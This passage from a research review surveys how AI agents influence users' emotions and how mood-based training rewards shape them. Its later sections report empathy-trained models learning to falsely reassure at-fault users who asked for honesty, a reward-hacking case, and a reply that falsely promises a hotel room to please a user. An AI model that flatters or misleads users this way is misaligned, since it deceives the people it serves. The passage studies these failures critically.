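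Social habit differs from the other routes because it explains why they would work with a machine. Several routes can operate at once. A frightened companion in a horror game might pass its fear to the player directly, or it might convince her that the corridor is dangerous. Either way she would be frightened, so researchers can separate the routes only in situations where they would produce different feelings. If the companion cowered from the player's own character, contagion would make her afraid, while inference might make her feel powerful.

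### Catching a feeling

Emotional contagion is the tendency to take on a feeling that another person or agent displays. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, by de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, summarises the usual explanation, which is that people automatically copy the facial expressions, voices and postures around them, and feedback from their own bodies then produces a similar feeling.

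Tsai, Bowring and colleagues (2012), in *A Study of Emotional Contagion with Virtual Characters*, tested this with almost nothing for people to copy. They showed 415 people one still picture of a computer-generated character, either smiling or neutral, and asked how happy they felt on a scale from 0 to 8. For Dia, a character from the game *Final Fantasy XIII*, the average was 5.96 with a smile and 4.04 without. To compare results across different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores:

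d = (M_smile − M_neutral) / SD

The published averages give an effect size (d) between 0.35 and 0.86 for the four characters. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The smallest effect, for a character called Ellie, is less certain than Tsai and colleagues report. They give a p-value below 0.001, but their own figures imply about 0.07.

These are big effects for one picture, and the procedure may have inflated them. People did not rate their own happiness before seeing the picture. They looked at a smile, knowing that questions about the character were coming, and then rated their own happiness, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

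The effect also shrank when people had something to think about. In a second experiment, 572 people saw the same pictures alongside a story about a coworker and said how likely they were to help the coworker decorate some offices. The average gap between smiling and neutral pictures fell from 1.5 to 0.5 points, and only Dia's smile still made a significant difference. In the last experiment, 293 people read the story with the decision already made for them, and the gap was 0.9 points. Tsai and colleagues conclude that making a decision dampens contagion. The evidence for this is thin, because only Ellie's smile had a significant effect in the last experiment, and Dia's gap had dropped to 0.4.

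Movement may also spread a mood. *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots* (Xu, 2015) describes an imitation game in which the mood a robot expressed through its gestures affected players' moods and performance.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people chat with a language model about assigned topics, ranging from gratitude to depression, for about five minutes each. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics for about a minute each and got no reply. After each topic, everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100. People who chatted were happier (d ≈ 0.5), and the gap was larger for gloomier topics. The two groups' opening messages were similar in length and tone, so the difference probably arose during the conversation.

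Heffner and colleagues had another language model score the tone of the messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's, but from a higher starting point:

chatbot's tone ≈ 3.9 + 0.59 × user's tone

A user whose tone scored 2 would get replies that scored about 5.1. The chatbot was therefore mirroring users' tone while also encouraging a more positive one. On negative topics, users became more positive as the conversation went on, as contagion predicts. But on positive topics they became slightly less positive, even though the chatbot was nearly always more cheerful than they were.

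Both changes could also occur if strong feelings simply fade during a conversation. The people who chatted had five minutes for their feelings to fade, while the writers had one minute. The chatbot also responded to what people told it, so some may have felt understood. Testing a chatbot that listened for five minutes in a flat tone would help separate these explanations.

### Reading a judgement from a smile

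A display can also work as information. Van Kleef's *How emotions regulate social life* (2009) proposed the "emotions as social information" model, in which other people's emotions affect an observer's behaviour through direct emotional reactions, inferences, or both. In *Exploring the Social Nature of Emotion*, Van Kleef adds that inference matters more when the observer is thinking harder. This fits Tsai and colleagues' finding that contagion was weaker when people had a story to consider. It also suggests that a pupil working on a fraction problem, or a player planning an attack, is unlikely to catch an agent's emotion.

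De Melo and colleagues set out how the inference might go. Psychologists who hold appraisal theories think that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event against their goals. An observer who sees both the event and the emotion can work backwards to the goals, which de Melo and colleagues call reverse appraisal:

appraisal: event + goals → emotion

reverse appraisal: event + emotion → goals

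They tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do fairly well if both cooperate. Each does better by exploiting a partner who cooperates, but if both try this, both do badly. Forty people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, who did not cooperate in the first round and then copied the player's previous move. For half the players, Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them. For the other half, he smiled after exploiting them and showed regret after mutual cooperation. People cooperated in 45 percent of rounds in the first group and 24 percent in the second (d of about 0.7). Ethan's expressions and strategy were the same in both groups, so the difference came from which outcome each expression followed.

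In another experiment, with 926 people, de Melo and colleagues sometimes replaced Ethan's smile with the sentence "I like this outcome". After mutual cooperation, people rated his likelihood of cooperating again at 3.70 out of 7 if he showed no reaction, 4.93 if he smiled and 4.68 if he only wrote the sentence. The sentence raised the rating almost as much as the smile did, although it gave people no face to copy. When Ethan had just exploited them, a smile made no significant difference, perhaps because they could already judge him by the betrayal.

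These experiments measured choices and expectations, while *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2021) examined feelings. It analysed 6,380 rounds of the same game, in which 319 people said after every round whether they felt joy, anger, sadness, regret or nothing much. Their partner was a program that played either a generous or an exploitative strategy, and its facial expressions suggested either that it valued cooperation or that it wanted to win.

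The partner's pattern of facial expressions affected players' feelings more than its strategy did. Players enjoyed mutual cooperation more if the partner smiled at it, and took more pleasure in exploiting the partner back if it smiled when it exploited them. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues checked whether players felt joy in the round after the partner smiled. About half did when the partner was generous and its expressions were cooperative, but hardly any did in the other three conditions, a difference that contagion does not easily explain.

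There are two reasons for caution. Players believed their partner was a person who could see the feelings they reported, so they may have adjusted their reports with that partner in mind. Their own choices also partly determined which outcomes they experienced, so the round-by-round comparisons were not fully random.

What users infer from an agent's display can also change how they judge an event, and so how they feel about it. De Melo and colleagues cite an experiment in which students reacted to a poor grade with more anger when other students showed anger, and with more sadness when the others showed sadness. Similarly, a learning companion that looks intrigued by a wrong answer might persuade a pupil that the mistake is interesting.

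### Feeling understood

In the best-known experiment on answering frustration, the program asked people how they felt, so it did not need an emotion detector. Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, had 70 people play a computer game for five minutes. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires. The first did not ask about emotions, and the second let people report problems and vent. In the third, the computer asked how frustrated they were and gave a reply that matched their answer, such as "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." It also asked whether this was right, expressed sympathy, and apologised for its part in the bad experience.

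Everyone then played a dull version of the game without delays, and could quit after three minutes. People who had received sympathy played longer than those whose feelings the computer had ignored (d of about 0.8). They also played longer than those who had only vented (d of about 1.2), so the chance to complain was evidently not enough to produce the effect.

Klein and colleagues interpret the extra playing time as a sign of relief, but they did not report a change in mood. People whose first game had run smoothly also played longer after the sympathetic questionnaire, and its effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on the frustrated players. If the program worked by relieving frustration, it should have had a larger effect on the frustrated players. Perhaps people kept playing out of politeness to a computer that seemed sympathetic. With only 11 or 12 people in each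 group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

A car simulator experiment was a sharper test, because contagion and feeling understood predict opposite results for an upset driver. In Jonsson, Nass and colleagues' *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (2005), 40 people watched five minutes of happy or disturbing film clips and then drove in a PlayStation game. A recorded passenger called Chris made the same 36 remarks to everyone, in an energetic, happy voice for half the drivers and a subdued, sad one for the rest. Drivers who heard the voice that matched their mood had less than half as many accidents as the others and talked to Chris more. Boing Boing's *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010) reports that upset drivers also enjoyed the drive more with the sad voice.

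The accident result is striking, but it comes from 40 people and is almost exactly at the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Matched drivers also reacted slightly faster to the sound of a horn, but not significantly. The Boing Boing article's explanation is that attending to an emotion unlike one's own takes effort, and that upset drivers felt the cheerful voice lacked empathy. The effort alone could account for the accidents. The questionnaire after the drive asked about the voice and how alert the drivers felt, not whether they were still upset, so the sad voice may have made upset people safer without making them feel any better.

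A person can also feel supported without feeling better. *Affective interaction* (Beale and Creed, 2009) reviews research on emotional agents. In one experiment from that period, described in *Establishing Rapport with Conversational Agents* (Wong, 2012), agents commented on a game of blackjack. Some talked about the player's results with empathy, and others talked about their own results. Players found the empathic agents more caring, likable and trustworthy, and felt more supported by them, but did not necessarily feel more positive.

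Language models have made empathic replies much more fluent, but researchers still tend to ask people to rate the reply or the conversation. In *Sympatheia* (2026), a paper on an emotionally adaptive voice assistant, 20 people listened to a user's question, saw a label for the user's emotion, and rated seven systems' spoken answers from 1 to 5 for emotional fit. The instructions told them to reward answers that acknowledged the feeling and not to give high scores for kindness alone. This is a good test of whether an answer seems understanding to a bystander, but the raters didn't have the user's problem, so their scores can't show whether the answer would have helped.

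In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or a chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, told them which it was, and gave them five minutes to exchange messages. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

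Among the 944 people in the final analysis, only those who had wanted AI support rated it higher than human support. Feeling understood therefore seems to depend on what a person hoped for as well as on the reply. Before the conversations, participants expected a person to be more supportive than an AI (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71), so someone who fears judgement may hear the same sympathetic sentence differently from someone who wants company. Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose one next time, whichever partner they had originally wanted, but these results don't show how much their mood changed.

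### Treating a machine like a person

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in their 1996 book *The Media Equation* that people treat computers and other media like real people. If so, a computer's display sets off responses that people have learned from a lifetime of dealing with one another, even if they don't believe the computer has feelings.

Some results fit this well. Wong describes a simulated job interview in which people rated synthetic characters with genuine-looking smiles above those with fake-looking smiles, and both above those with neutral faces. Researchers had found the same pattern with human smiles.

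A stricter test compares the same display from a person and from a machine. *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) did this in customer service. According to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), 155 people asked for help with an item missing from an order. Some believed they were talking to a human employee and others to a bot, and the agent either stayed neutral or used many words such as "delighted" and "happy". Cheerfulness improved ratings of the service when people believed the agent was human, but had no effect when they believed it was a bot.

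Han, Yin and Zhang propose that two processes oppose each other. Contagion makes the customer's experience more pleasant, while the surprise of a machine claiming to be delighted makes it less so. If that is right, people apply their social habits to machines, but they also have expectations about machines that can cancel the benefit. The researchers measured opinions of the service, so some customers may have cheered up and still given the bot an ordinary score.

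Their result also limits how widely the evidence for inference applies. The players in Angelika-Nikita and colleagues' analysis thought a human was smiling at them. People who know they are playing against a program may care less about what its smile implies.

### When a display fails or backfires

The inference account most directly predicts that a badly timed display will fail. Ethan's smile encouraged cooperation when it followed cooperation, but people cooperated far less when he smiled after exploiting them. People who want to feel understood should also mind a badly timed smile. Simple contagion doesn't explain why timing would matter, since the smile is equally cheerful in both cases.

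Wong had 36 people retell a sequence of events to an on-screen face. People took longer when its expressions didn't suit the story. Wong suggests that they may have been working harder to make themselves understood, or that the expressions made them anxious, although language barriers might also explain the delay.

An agent can also change its emotion too quickly. Jonsson and colleagues warn that a car voice that followed every small change in the driver's mood would be exhausting and would seem unstable rather than empathetic. The Boing Boing article describes the opposite problem, a voice that keeps its first emotion whatever the driver feels. Jonsson and colleagues recommend following longer moods as well as brief emotions, but they did not test how quickly the voice should change.

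An agent's words, voice and face can contradict one another, especially when developers build them as separate components. In *The Importance of Multimodal Emotion Conditioning and Affect Consistency*, Chang, Sohn and colleagues (2023) showed 199 people a virtual student called Lexi, who had to explain herself to a teacher. People perceived her intended emotion most strongly when her words, voice, face and gestures all expressed it. Changing one of them weakened the impression, though her gestures mattered less than her voice and face. Under both contagion and inference, such a mismatch should weaken the agent's effect on the user's feelings, because the user has a weaker feeling to catch and less certain evidence of what the agent thinks. Chang and colleagues did not test this, since they asked people which emotion they saw in Lexi and did not measure what people felt themselves.

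Exaggeration is harder to explain by contagion, since a stronger display should be more contagious. *EmojiVoice* (2025) describes a synthetic robot voice that takes its expression from emojis in the text. In ordinary assistant conversations, one listener found the voice too emotional, "like a robot that is judging you". The developers blame the script, because they had made a language model add emojis to routine exchanges. For storytelling, listeners preferred the same voice to two plainer ones, and one said that "you can never be too expressive in storytelling".

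The difference could come from what people infer from the agent's tone. A dramatic answer to a small request suggests that the agent thinks something serious has happened, which may be why one of the Aalborg participants felt that the spaceship overreacted. Social rules about how much emotion suits an occasion would lead to the same reaction, because they allow more emotion in a story than in an answer about the weather. Repetition causes a different problem, as one listener said that another of the voices, which was uniformly pleasant, was interesting at first but became boring over time.

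Finally, the user may think the emotion is fake. In Han, Yin and Zhang's second experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook. Those who approached the exchange as a social one tended to appreciate a cheerful bot, while those who just wanted the transaction done had a worse experience with it. However, people described their approach after the chat, so an irritating bot may have put some of them in a businesslike mood. A third experiment, with 177 students, supported the explanation that people can react badly because they don't expect a machine to have emotions.

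Disbelief in an agent's display should most weaken a user's sense of being understood, because a reply that seems empty shows no understanding. It should matter least for emotional contagion. Participants in Tsai and colleagues' study presumably did not think that a picture of a game character was happy, but its smile still raised the happiness they reported. If people respond to machines out of social habit, a fake display from a machine should bother them about as much as one from a person. In the job interviews, even a fake-looking smile did better than no smile.

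Klein and colleagues' program got a good response even though it called itself "this computer" while apologising. It named the user's frustration and asked whether that was right, but never claimed to be frustrated. Nobody has shown that this restraint caused the good response. Still, the customers who disliked the cheerful bot were reacting to a machine that said it was delighted, and that claim is much easier to disbelieve.

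## How can a change of feeling be planned?

An agent that can ease frustration with a sympathetic sentence still has to decide when to say it and what to do next. To plan a change of feeling, it needs to estimate how the person's feelings would change if it did nothing, and how they would change with each action it could take.

### How students' feelings changed from turn to turn

In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2025) studied how feelings followed one another in conversations with PyTutor, a programming tutor that runs on the language model GPT-4o. PyTutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds complete solutions. Over two semesters, it exchanged 16,986 turns with 261 undergraduates at three American institutions. The published percentages imply that about 8,500 of those turns came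 from students.

Three language models rated the valence of each turn from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They did not ask the students how they felt. They then divided the student turns by valence into thirds, labelled negative, neutral and positive. The transition matrix below gives the probability of each state on a student's next turn, given the current one.

| State now | Negative next | Neutral next | Positive next |
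|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Positive | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The diagonal shows how persistent each state is. If a student has probability P of staying in a state at each turn, the average length of a stay, or dwell time, is

dwell time = 1 + P + P² + … = 1 / (1 − P)

A student who enters a state spends one turn in it, has probability P of still being in it for a second, P² for a third, and so on. Adding these gives an average stay of 2.33 turns for positive states, 1.96 for negative ones and 1.41 for neutral ones.

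If these probabilities held turn after turn, the share of turns in each state would settle at a constant level. The negative share, for example, would have to satisfy

negative = 0.49 × negative + 0.33 × neutral + 0.22 × positive

Solving this equation together with those for the other two states gives the first row of the next table. The second row assumes a tutor that is better at rescuing students, so the chance of moving from negative to positive is 0.10 higher and the chance of staying negative is 0.10 lower. The third row assumes a tutor that is better at preventing lapses, so the chance of moving from positive to negative is 0.10 lower and the chance of staying positive is 0.10 higher.

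| Long-run share of turns | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probabilities | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| More rescues | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Fewer lapses | 27% | 23% | 50% |

If the tutor's success rate at moving students out of a negative state rises by ten percentage points, the share of positive turns rises by only four. The tutor has this chance in only about a third of turns, and students who recover soon change state again. Preventing lapses from the positive state helps more, because students spend more turns there. If the matrix could be trusted, a planner that reacted only to distress would therefore miss some of its best opportunities.

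There are reasons not to trust it that far. A third of turns fall in the bottom third however cheerful the students are, and the models labelled only 9 percent of turns as frustration or anxiety. Some "positive" turns were probably no better than neutral, because three quarters of all turns had a valence of about 5 or less, the middle of the scale.

Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal also had no human-coded turns to check the labels against. One random labeling mistake in the middle of a steady mood creates two false changes, so feelings may have lasted longer than the dwell times suggest. In the model, the chance of recovering also depends only on the current state, so it is the same for a student who has been stuck for ten turns as for one who has just become stuck.

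The matrix also doesn't measure the tutor's effect on students. They may have cheered up because their code finally ran, and there was no comparison group working without PyTutor. A student who quit in frustration left no next turn to count, so the matrix probably overstates how often students recovered.

Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal suggest that tutors could intervene at neutral moments, because students moved from neutral to positive more often than to negative (38 percent against 33). But 43 percent of all turns are positive in the long run, so a positive turn follows a neutral one slightly less often than it follows the average turn. A neutral turn is therefore a weak predictor of how the student will feel next.

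### Rules written in advance

To choose between actions, an agent needs a separate matrix for each of them:

P(next feeling | current feeling, action)

A hint might, for example, move frustrated students to a positive state 35 percent of the time, while sympathy does so only 25 percent of the time. PyTutor's matrix cannot show such a difference because it averages over everything the tutor did.

In the simplest planners, which don't use probabilities, a designer decides what the agent should do about each detected feeling, as Picard did for her imaginary piano teacher. Irfan, Narayanan and Kennedy (2020), in *Dynamic Emotional Language Adaptation in Multiparty Interactions with Agents*, used rules to control the mood of a storytelling character at Disney Research. The designer sets five personality traits, which determine the character's usual mood. The mood improves if the user was friendly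 in the past, and the effects of events fade at a steady rate. Anyone can read such rules and see why the character is cheerful. But rules apply the designer's guess to every user, and an agent that doesn't learn will repeat a wrong guess indefinitely.

A rule can also describe a path. In music therapy, the iso principle is to start with music that matches the patient's mood and then change the music gradually towards the mood the therapist wants. An agent could do the same with its voice. If it reaches the target in n steps, its display at step k would be

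display = user's starting point + (k / n) × (target − user's starting point)

Suppose a player is frightened, with a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.8, and the target is calm, with a valence of 0.6 and an arousal of 0.2. The agent's voice would start at the player's position and move to the target in four steps, passing through (−0.3, 0.65), (0, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.35).

The principle combines mirroring the player's emotion with moving her toward a target emotion, so the first step could make her more frightened. Unless the agent checked her response before each step, it would also keep brightening its voice on a fixed schedule even if she stayed afraid. The car-voice experiment doesn't show whether a gradual shift works, because each driver heard the same emotion throughout the drive.

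### Learning how each person reacts

The Disney system uses more than rules to choose what the character says. A writer prepared versions of each line in about eight emotions, and the system picks one version. It treats the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of planning when the true state cannot be observed directly. The system gives a probability to each emotion the user might be feeling instead of settling on one, such as happiness.

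After the character speaks, a camera records the user's face for half a second. Software estimates pleasure from the face and the words, arousal from the face, and dominance from the loudness of the voice. The system updates its probabilities, simulates how the user might react to each available emotion, and chooses the one with the best expected result. In Irfan and colleagues' example settings, it simulates only one step beyond the immediate reaction.

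At first, the system assumes that people will probably feel something close to whatever the character displays, which amounts to assuming emotional contagion. It then counts how each user really responds, as far as its sensors can tell. At the next meeting, it combines that person's record with the average for everyone:

P = 0.8 × P(this user) + 0.2 × P(all users)

If a joyful line has left this user joyful 60 percent of the time but the average user only 30 percent, and the user's own history has a weight of 0.8 and the average 0.2, the estimated chance that the line will leave this user joyful is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 54 percent. The plan is therefore customised to the user, unlike a general rule.

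The reward, the number that the system tries to make as large as possible, combines the user's pleasure with the character's consistency:

reward = w₁ × (change in user's pleasure) / 2 − w₂ × (distance between displayed emotion and character's mood) / (2√3)

The weights depend on how agreeable the character is. In the experiment, the agreeable version gave the user's pleasure a weight of 0.67 and its own mood 0.33, while the disagreeable version used 0.10 and 0.90. Suppose a cheerful line would raise the user's pleasure by 0.4 but lies at a distance of 1 from the character's mood. The line would be worth about +0.04 to the agreeable character and −0.24 to the disagreeable one, so the disagreeable character would do better to stay in its mood, even if that did nothing for the user.

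Irfan and colleagues tried this with 16 people, who talked in pairs to a character that had put a friend's family heirloom in a smoothie. The agreeable version of the character chose pleasant emotions about 98 percent of the time, and the disagreeable version chose mostly unpleasant ones. People recognised the difference in personality. But the questionnaires were about the character, so they don't measure how the listeners felt. Two conversations with each version were also too few to test whether learning about individuals helped.

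### Scripting an emotional arc

Planning a conversation only one step ahead works poorly when a person needs to feel worse before feeling better, for example by talking about something painful. *EmoTrace* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plans emotional-support dialogues in three stages, called the initial impact zone, the turbulence zone and the integration zone.

One language model plays the person seeking help and another plays the counsellor. The counsellor follows its own sequence of noticing, exploring and transforming an emotion, based on emotion-focused therapy. After each exchange, a control module estimates which stage the help-seeker has reached and how the counsellor's reply might affect them, then guides the help-seeker's model on which emotion to express next. The guidance sets a direction and an intensity but allows ups and downs within a stage.

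The researchers used the resulting 1,114 conversations to train a counselling model. In tests with simulated help-seekers, language models rated it 4.51 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.48 for the model it was built from. Ten human raters, four of them psychology experts, also preferred it to two other models.

However, the help-seeker in the training conversations improves partly because the control module steers them towards improvement, so the counsellor's words may get credit for changes they would not cause in anyone else. Weng and colleagues also kept only conversations that passed through all three stages without staying too long in one, so the training data include many emotional ups and downs but no one who remains stuck.

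### Training on a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning leaves more of the planning to the model. The model tries out replies, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned high rewards. Nobody has to write the steps, so the plan depends heavily on what the reward measures.

An agent can plan a change of feeling without measuring the user's feelings. *Self-EmoQ* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose the emotion of an agent's next reply before producing the words and the voice. The reward depends on whether the choice matches the label in a collection of dialogues, and on GPT-4o's assessment of how well the choice fits a psychological theory of emotions. Such an agent learns to sound plausible, and it could get a perfect score even if its replies made the user miserable.

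In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for changing the mood of a user simulated by another language model. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting practical advice or wanting someone to listen. After every reply, the simulator writes out what the reply means, whether it fits the wish, and what the user thinks and feels about it. It then raises or lowers the user's emotion score by up to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

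The conversation lasts for at most ten turns, although an appendix gives the number as eight. It can end early if the character becomes fully satisfied or too unhappy to continue. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

reward = e_T / 100

Here e_T is the emotion score at the last turn, T. A conversation that leaves the character at 72 receives a reward of 0.72, regardless of the scores at earlier turns. In principle, the model could therefore learn to say something unwelcome early on if that led to a higher final score.

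The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They instructed it to improve a friend's mood or make the relationship closer. Its average test score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that reached full satisfaction rose from 2 to 42 percent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. The model barely got worse at mathematics. The best version wrote down its reasoning before each reply, and the same training without that step reached only 61.7.

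During training, the model came to praise people and express deeper empathy much more often, but it still rarely gave advice. That suits many of the simulated users, since only 58 in 500 wanted advice for solving their problems.

The result shows that a small model can learn to score well on this simulator, which supplied both the rewards and the test scores. Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores verifiable because each follows from explicit reasoning about the character. But the scores can't be checked against a person's feelings, because the character is simulated. They cite evidence that the scores correlate with a questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy, but these correlations do not establish that a real user would feel better.

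The scores also depend heavily on how easy the simulated users are to please. The researchers built stricter users that hid their wishes and responded well only to replies that addressed them. The model that had scored 79.2 scored 59.6 with these users. A model trained on the stricter users did even worse, scoring 44.7 on the same test. Perhaps the small model pleased them so rarely that it had few successes to learn from.

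### Rewarding the better of several replies

A user's final mood is a crude measure of what an agent achieved. If a user arrives furious and leaves merely annoyed, the conversation might score 0.3 even though no reply could have done better. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward called the emotion advantage, which compares different replies to the same message. The paper's system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a hotel.

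LUSTER produces several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive reaction counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for a reply is

emotion advantage = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four replies score +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best reply earns 1.41 and the worst −1.41. If all four please the user, there is nothing to learn from the comparison and the system discards it. A cheerful user therefore gives the agent no credit for having arrived cheerful. (One of the two training algorithms tried in RLVER makes a similar comparison between whole conversations.)

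The emotion advantage depends only on the user's next reaction, so a reply that disappoints now but helps later would score lower than a pleasant one. Feng and colleagues therefore tested it alone and together with a reward for completing the whole task. All the versions in the table had already learned from human dialogues how to label emotions.

| Further training | Tasks completed | User sentiment (−1 to 1) | Errors in replies |
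|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion advantage only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Errors here are details that a reply leaves out or invents. Simulated users were happiest but completed the fewest tasks when the model was trained on the emotion advantage alone. For example, a reply that wrongly promises a hotel room can please a user who later finds there is no room. Training on the combined rewards lost most of the gain in sentiment but led to the most completed tasks. Training another language model on the emotion advantage alone slightly increased the number of tasks it completed, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

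### What a mood reward leaves out

In RLVER, 66 of the 500 simulated users wanted the listener to agree that they were not at fault, and another 57 wanted sincere praise for what they had done. The model could not see these wishes. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what the model would learn from these users. They repeated the training with the share of users who wanted validation ranging from none to half, then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

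Before training, the model told 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. It rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users. The models also reassured more of the posters whom readers had cleared, so they had become readier to reassure everyone, not unable to distinguish between the two groups.

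Asking for honesty made little difference. In the models trained with validation-seekers, reassurance of at-fault posters rose by 13 points when the posters made no request and by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong. A Reddit forum's verdict doesn't establish who was really at fault, but the training made posters who asked for honesty less likely to get it.

The model in the Reddit test was rewarded for leaving users in a better mood, and it did so. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers intended. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking in another empathy-trained model when the reward was a single number from a learned scoring model. In the Reddit test, replacing the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation did not remove the effect, probably because the rater could see how the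 users reacted.

Common tests of empathy and flattery also failed to detect the change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that a warm reply can still name the person's fault, so measuring warmth does not show whether the agent agrees too easily. They then looked at six usable empathy-trained models released by other groups. Compared with the models they were built from, five more often reassured posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, though the models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

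These rewards don't measure learning either. A pupil could finish a conversation about fractions with a score of 95 out of 100 and be no better at adding fractions. PyTutor's logs include a rating of how helpful each turn was for learning, but language models produced these ratings, and they can't replace a test the following week.

It is less clear whether a mood reward serves the user's own goal. RLVER takes some account of what the user wants by tying the emotion score to a wish, but that wish applies to a single conversation. Someone who wants to hear tonight that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault may also want to keep the friend. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it learned to serve the stated wish and told at least 96 percent of those seeking validation that they were not in the wrong, whether or not they were at fault.

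### Adding safety to the reward

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewarding several things at once and subtracting a penalty for unsafe actions:

reward = w₁ × engagement + w₂ × emotional fit − w₃ × (1 if the action is unsafe, otherwise 0)

A penalty alone is a price that an agent can afford to pay. If each turn of engagement is worth 1 and the penalty is 5, an unsafe remark that keeps someone talking for six more turns is profitable. Keerthana and Gupta therefore add a limit, d, on the total emotional or ethical cost:

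expected total cost ≤ d

During training, the penalty for additional harm rises whenever the average harm exceeds the limit, so that more engagement can no longer make up for more harm. However, because the limit applies to an average, a system could satisfy it while a few vulnerable users suffered nearly all the harm. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm and build software to detect it. If that software didn't count false reassurance, the Reddit problem would remain. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results.

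*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests a narrower change, a penalty for replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05, and one below 0.3 would lose nothing, so the agent would have no incentive to become hostile. These numbers are a theoretical starting point. The penalty would discourage an agent from getting angry along with an angry user, but it would also discourage the matching step of the iso principle. It would not penalize a calm, neutral reply that told someone at fault they had done nothing wrong.

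The experiments suggest more direct remedies. LUSTER completed more tasks when its reward included completing them, so a tutor's reward could include the pupil's results on later problems. In the Reddit test, the model stayed close to its original behaviour when none of the simulated users wanted validation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend that developers check and report the mix of users they train on, as they would the reward. Even doing so would not guarantee a good outcome for people who return every day, because a reply's immediate appeal can be a poor guide to its long-term value.

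### Tests on people's own feelings

The evaluation of LUSTER comes closest to testing a planning method on real feelings. Feng and colleagues paid people online to complete tasks with a system and then rate their own sentiment from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 for LUSTER, 4.05 for a version without the emotion training, and 3.86 for an older emotional system called EmoLoop, with 86 to 99 ratings for each. The paper reports a significant difference only between LUSTER and EmoLoop, which differ in much more than their treatment of emotion.

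People did not rate their feelings beforehand, so the scores can't show whether their feelings changed. LUSTER's training had also rewarded task success, and 91 percent of its users said it gave them all the information they needed, compared with 88 percent for the version without emotion training. Some users may simply have been pleased that it worked. LUSTER also asked clarifying questions in 73 percent of conversations, up from 53 percent, which might improve both the result and the user's mood.

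People who talked to the robot that was instructed to evoke a named emotion reported their feelings, but that study had no control condition. RLVER's users were all simulated, and the Reddit posters never saw the replies.

Nobody has therefore shown that any of these planners can move a real person from one feeling to another chosen in advance. A test would need to measure people's feelings before and after the plan. To find out whether customising the plan helps, it would also need a group whose members each got a plan the agent had made for somebody else. If their feelings changed as much as those of people who got their own plans, customising would have added nothing.

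## Does it make games and other entertainment better?

Games are well suited to planned changes of feeling because players already expect games to affect their emotions. In their survey of the field, *Affective Game Computing*, Yannakakis and Melhart (2023) argue that players are more open to personalised experiences than people using computers for any other purpose. In their version of the affective loop, the game first provokes a feeling, then senses the player's reaction and adapts.

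Game designers rarely want players to feel good all the time. *Emotion in games* (2015) describes how designers try out game mechanics to produce particular sequences of emotions, which can include fear, stress and frustration.

### Why people pay to be frightened

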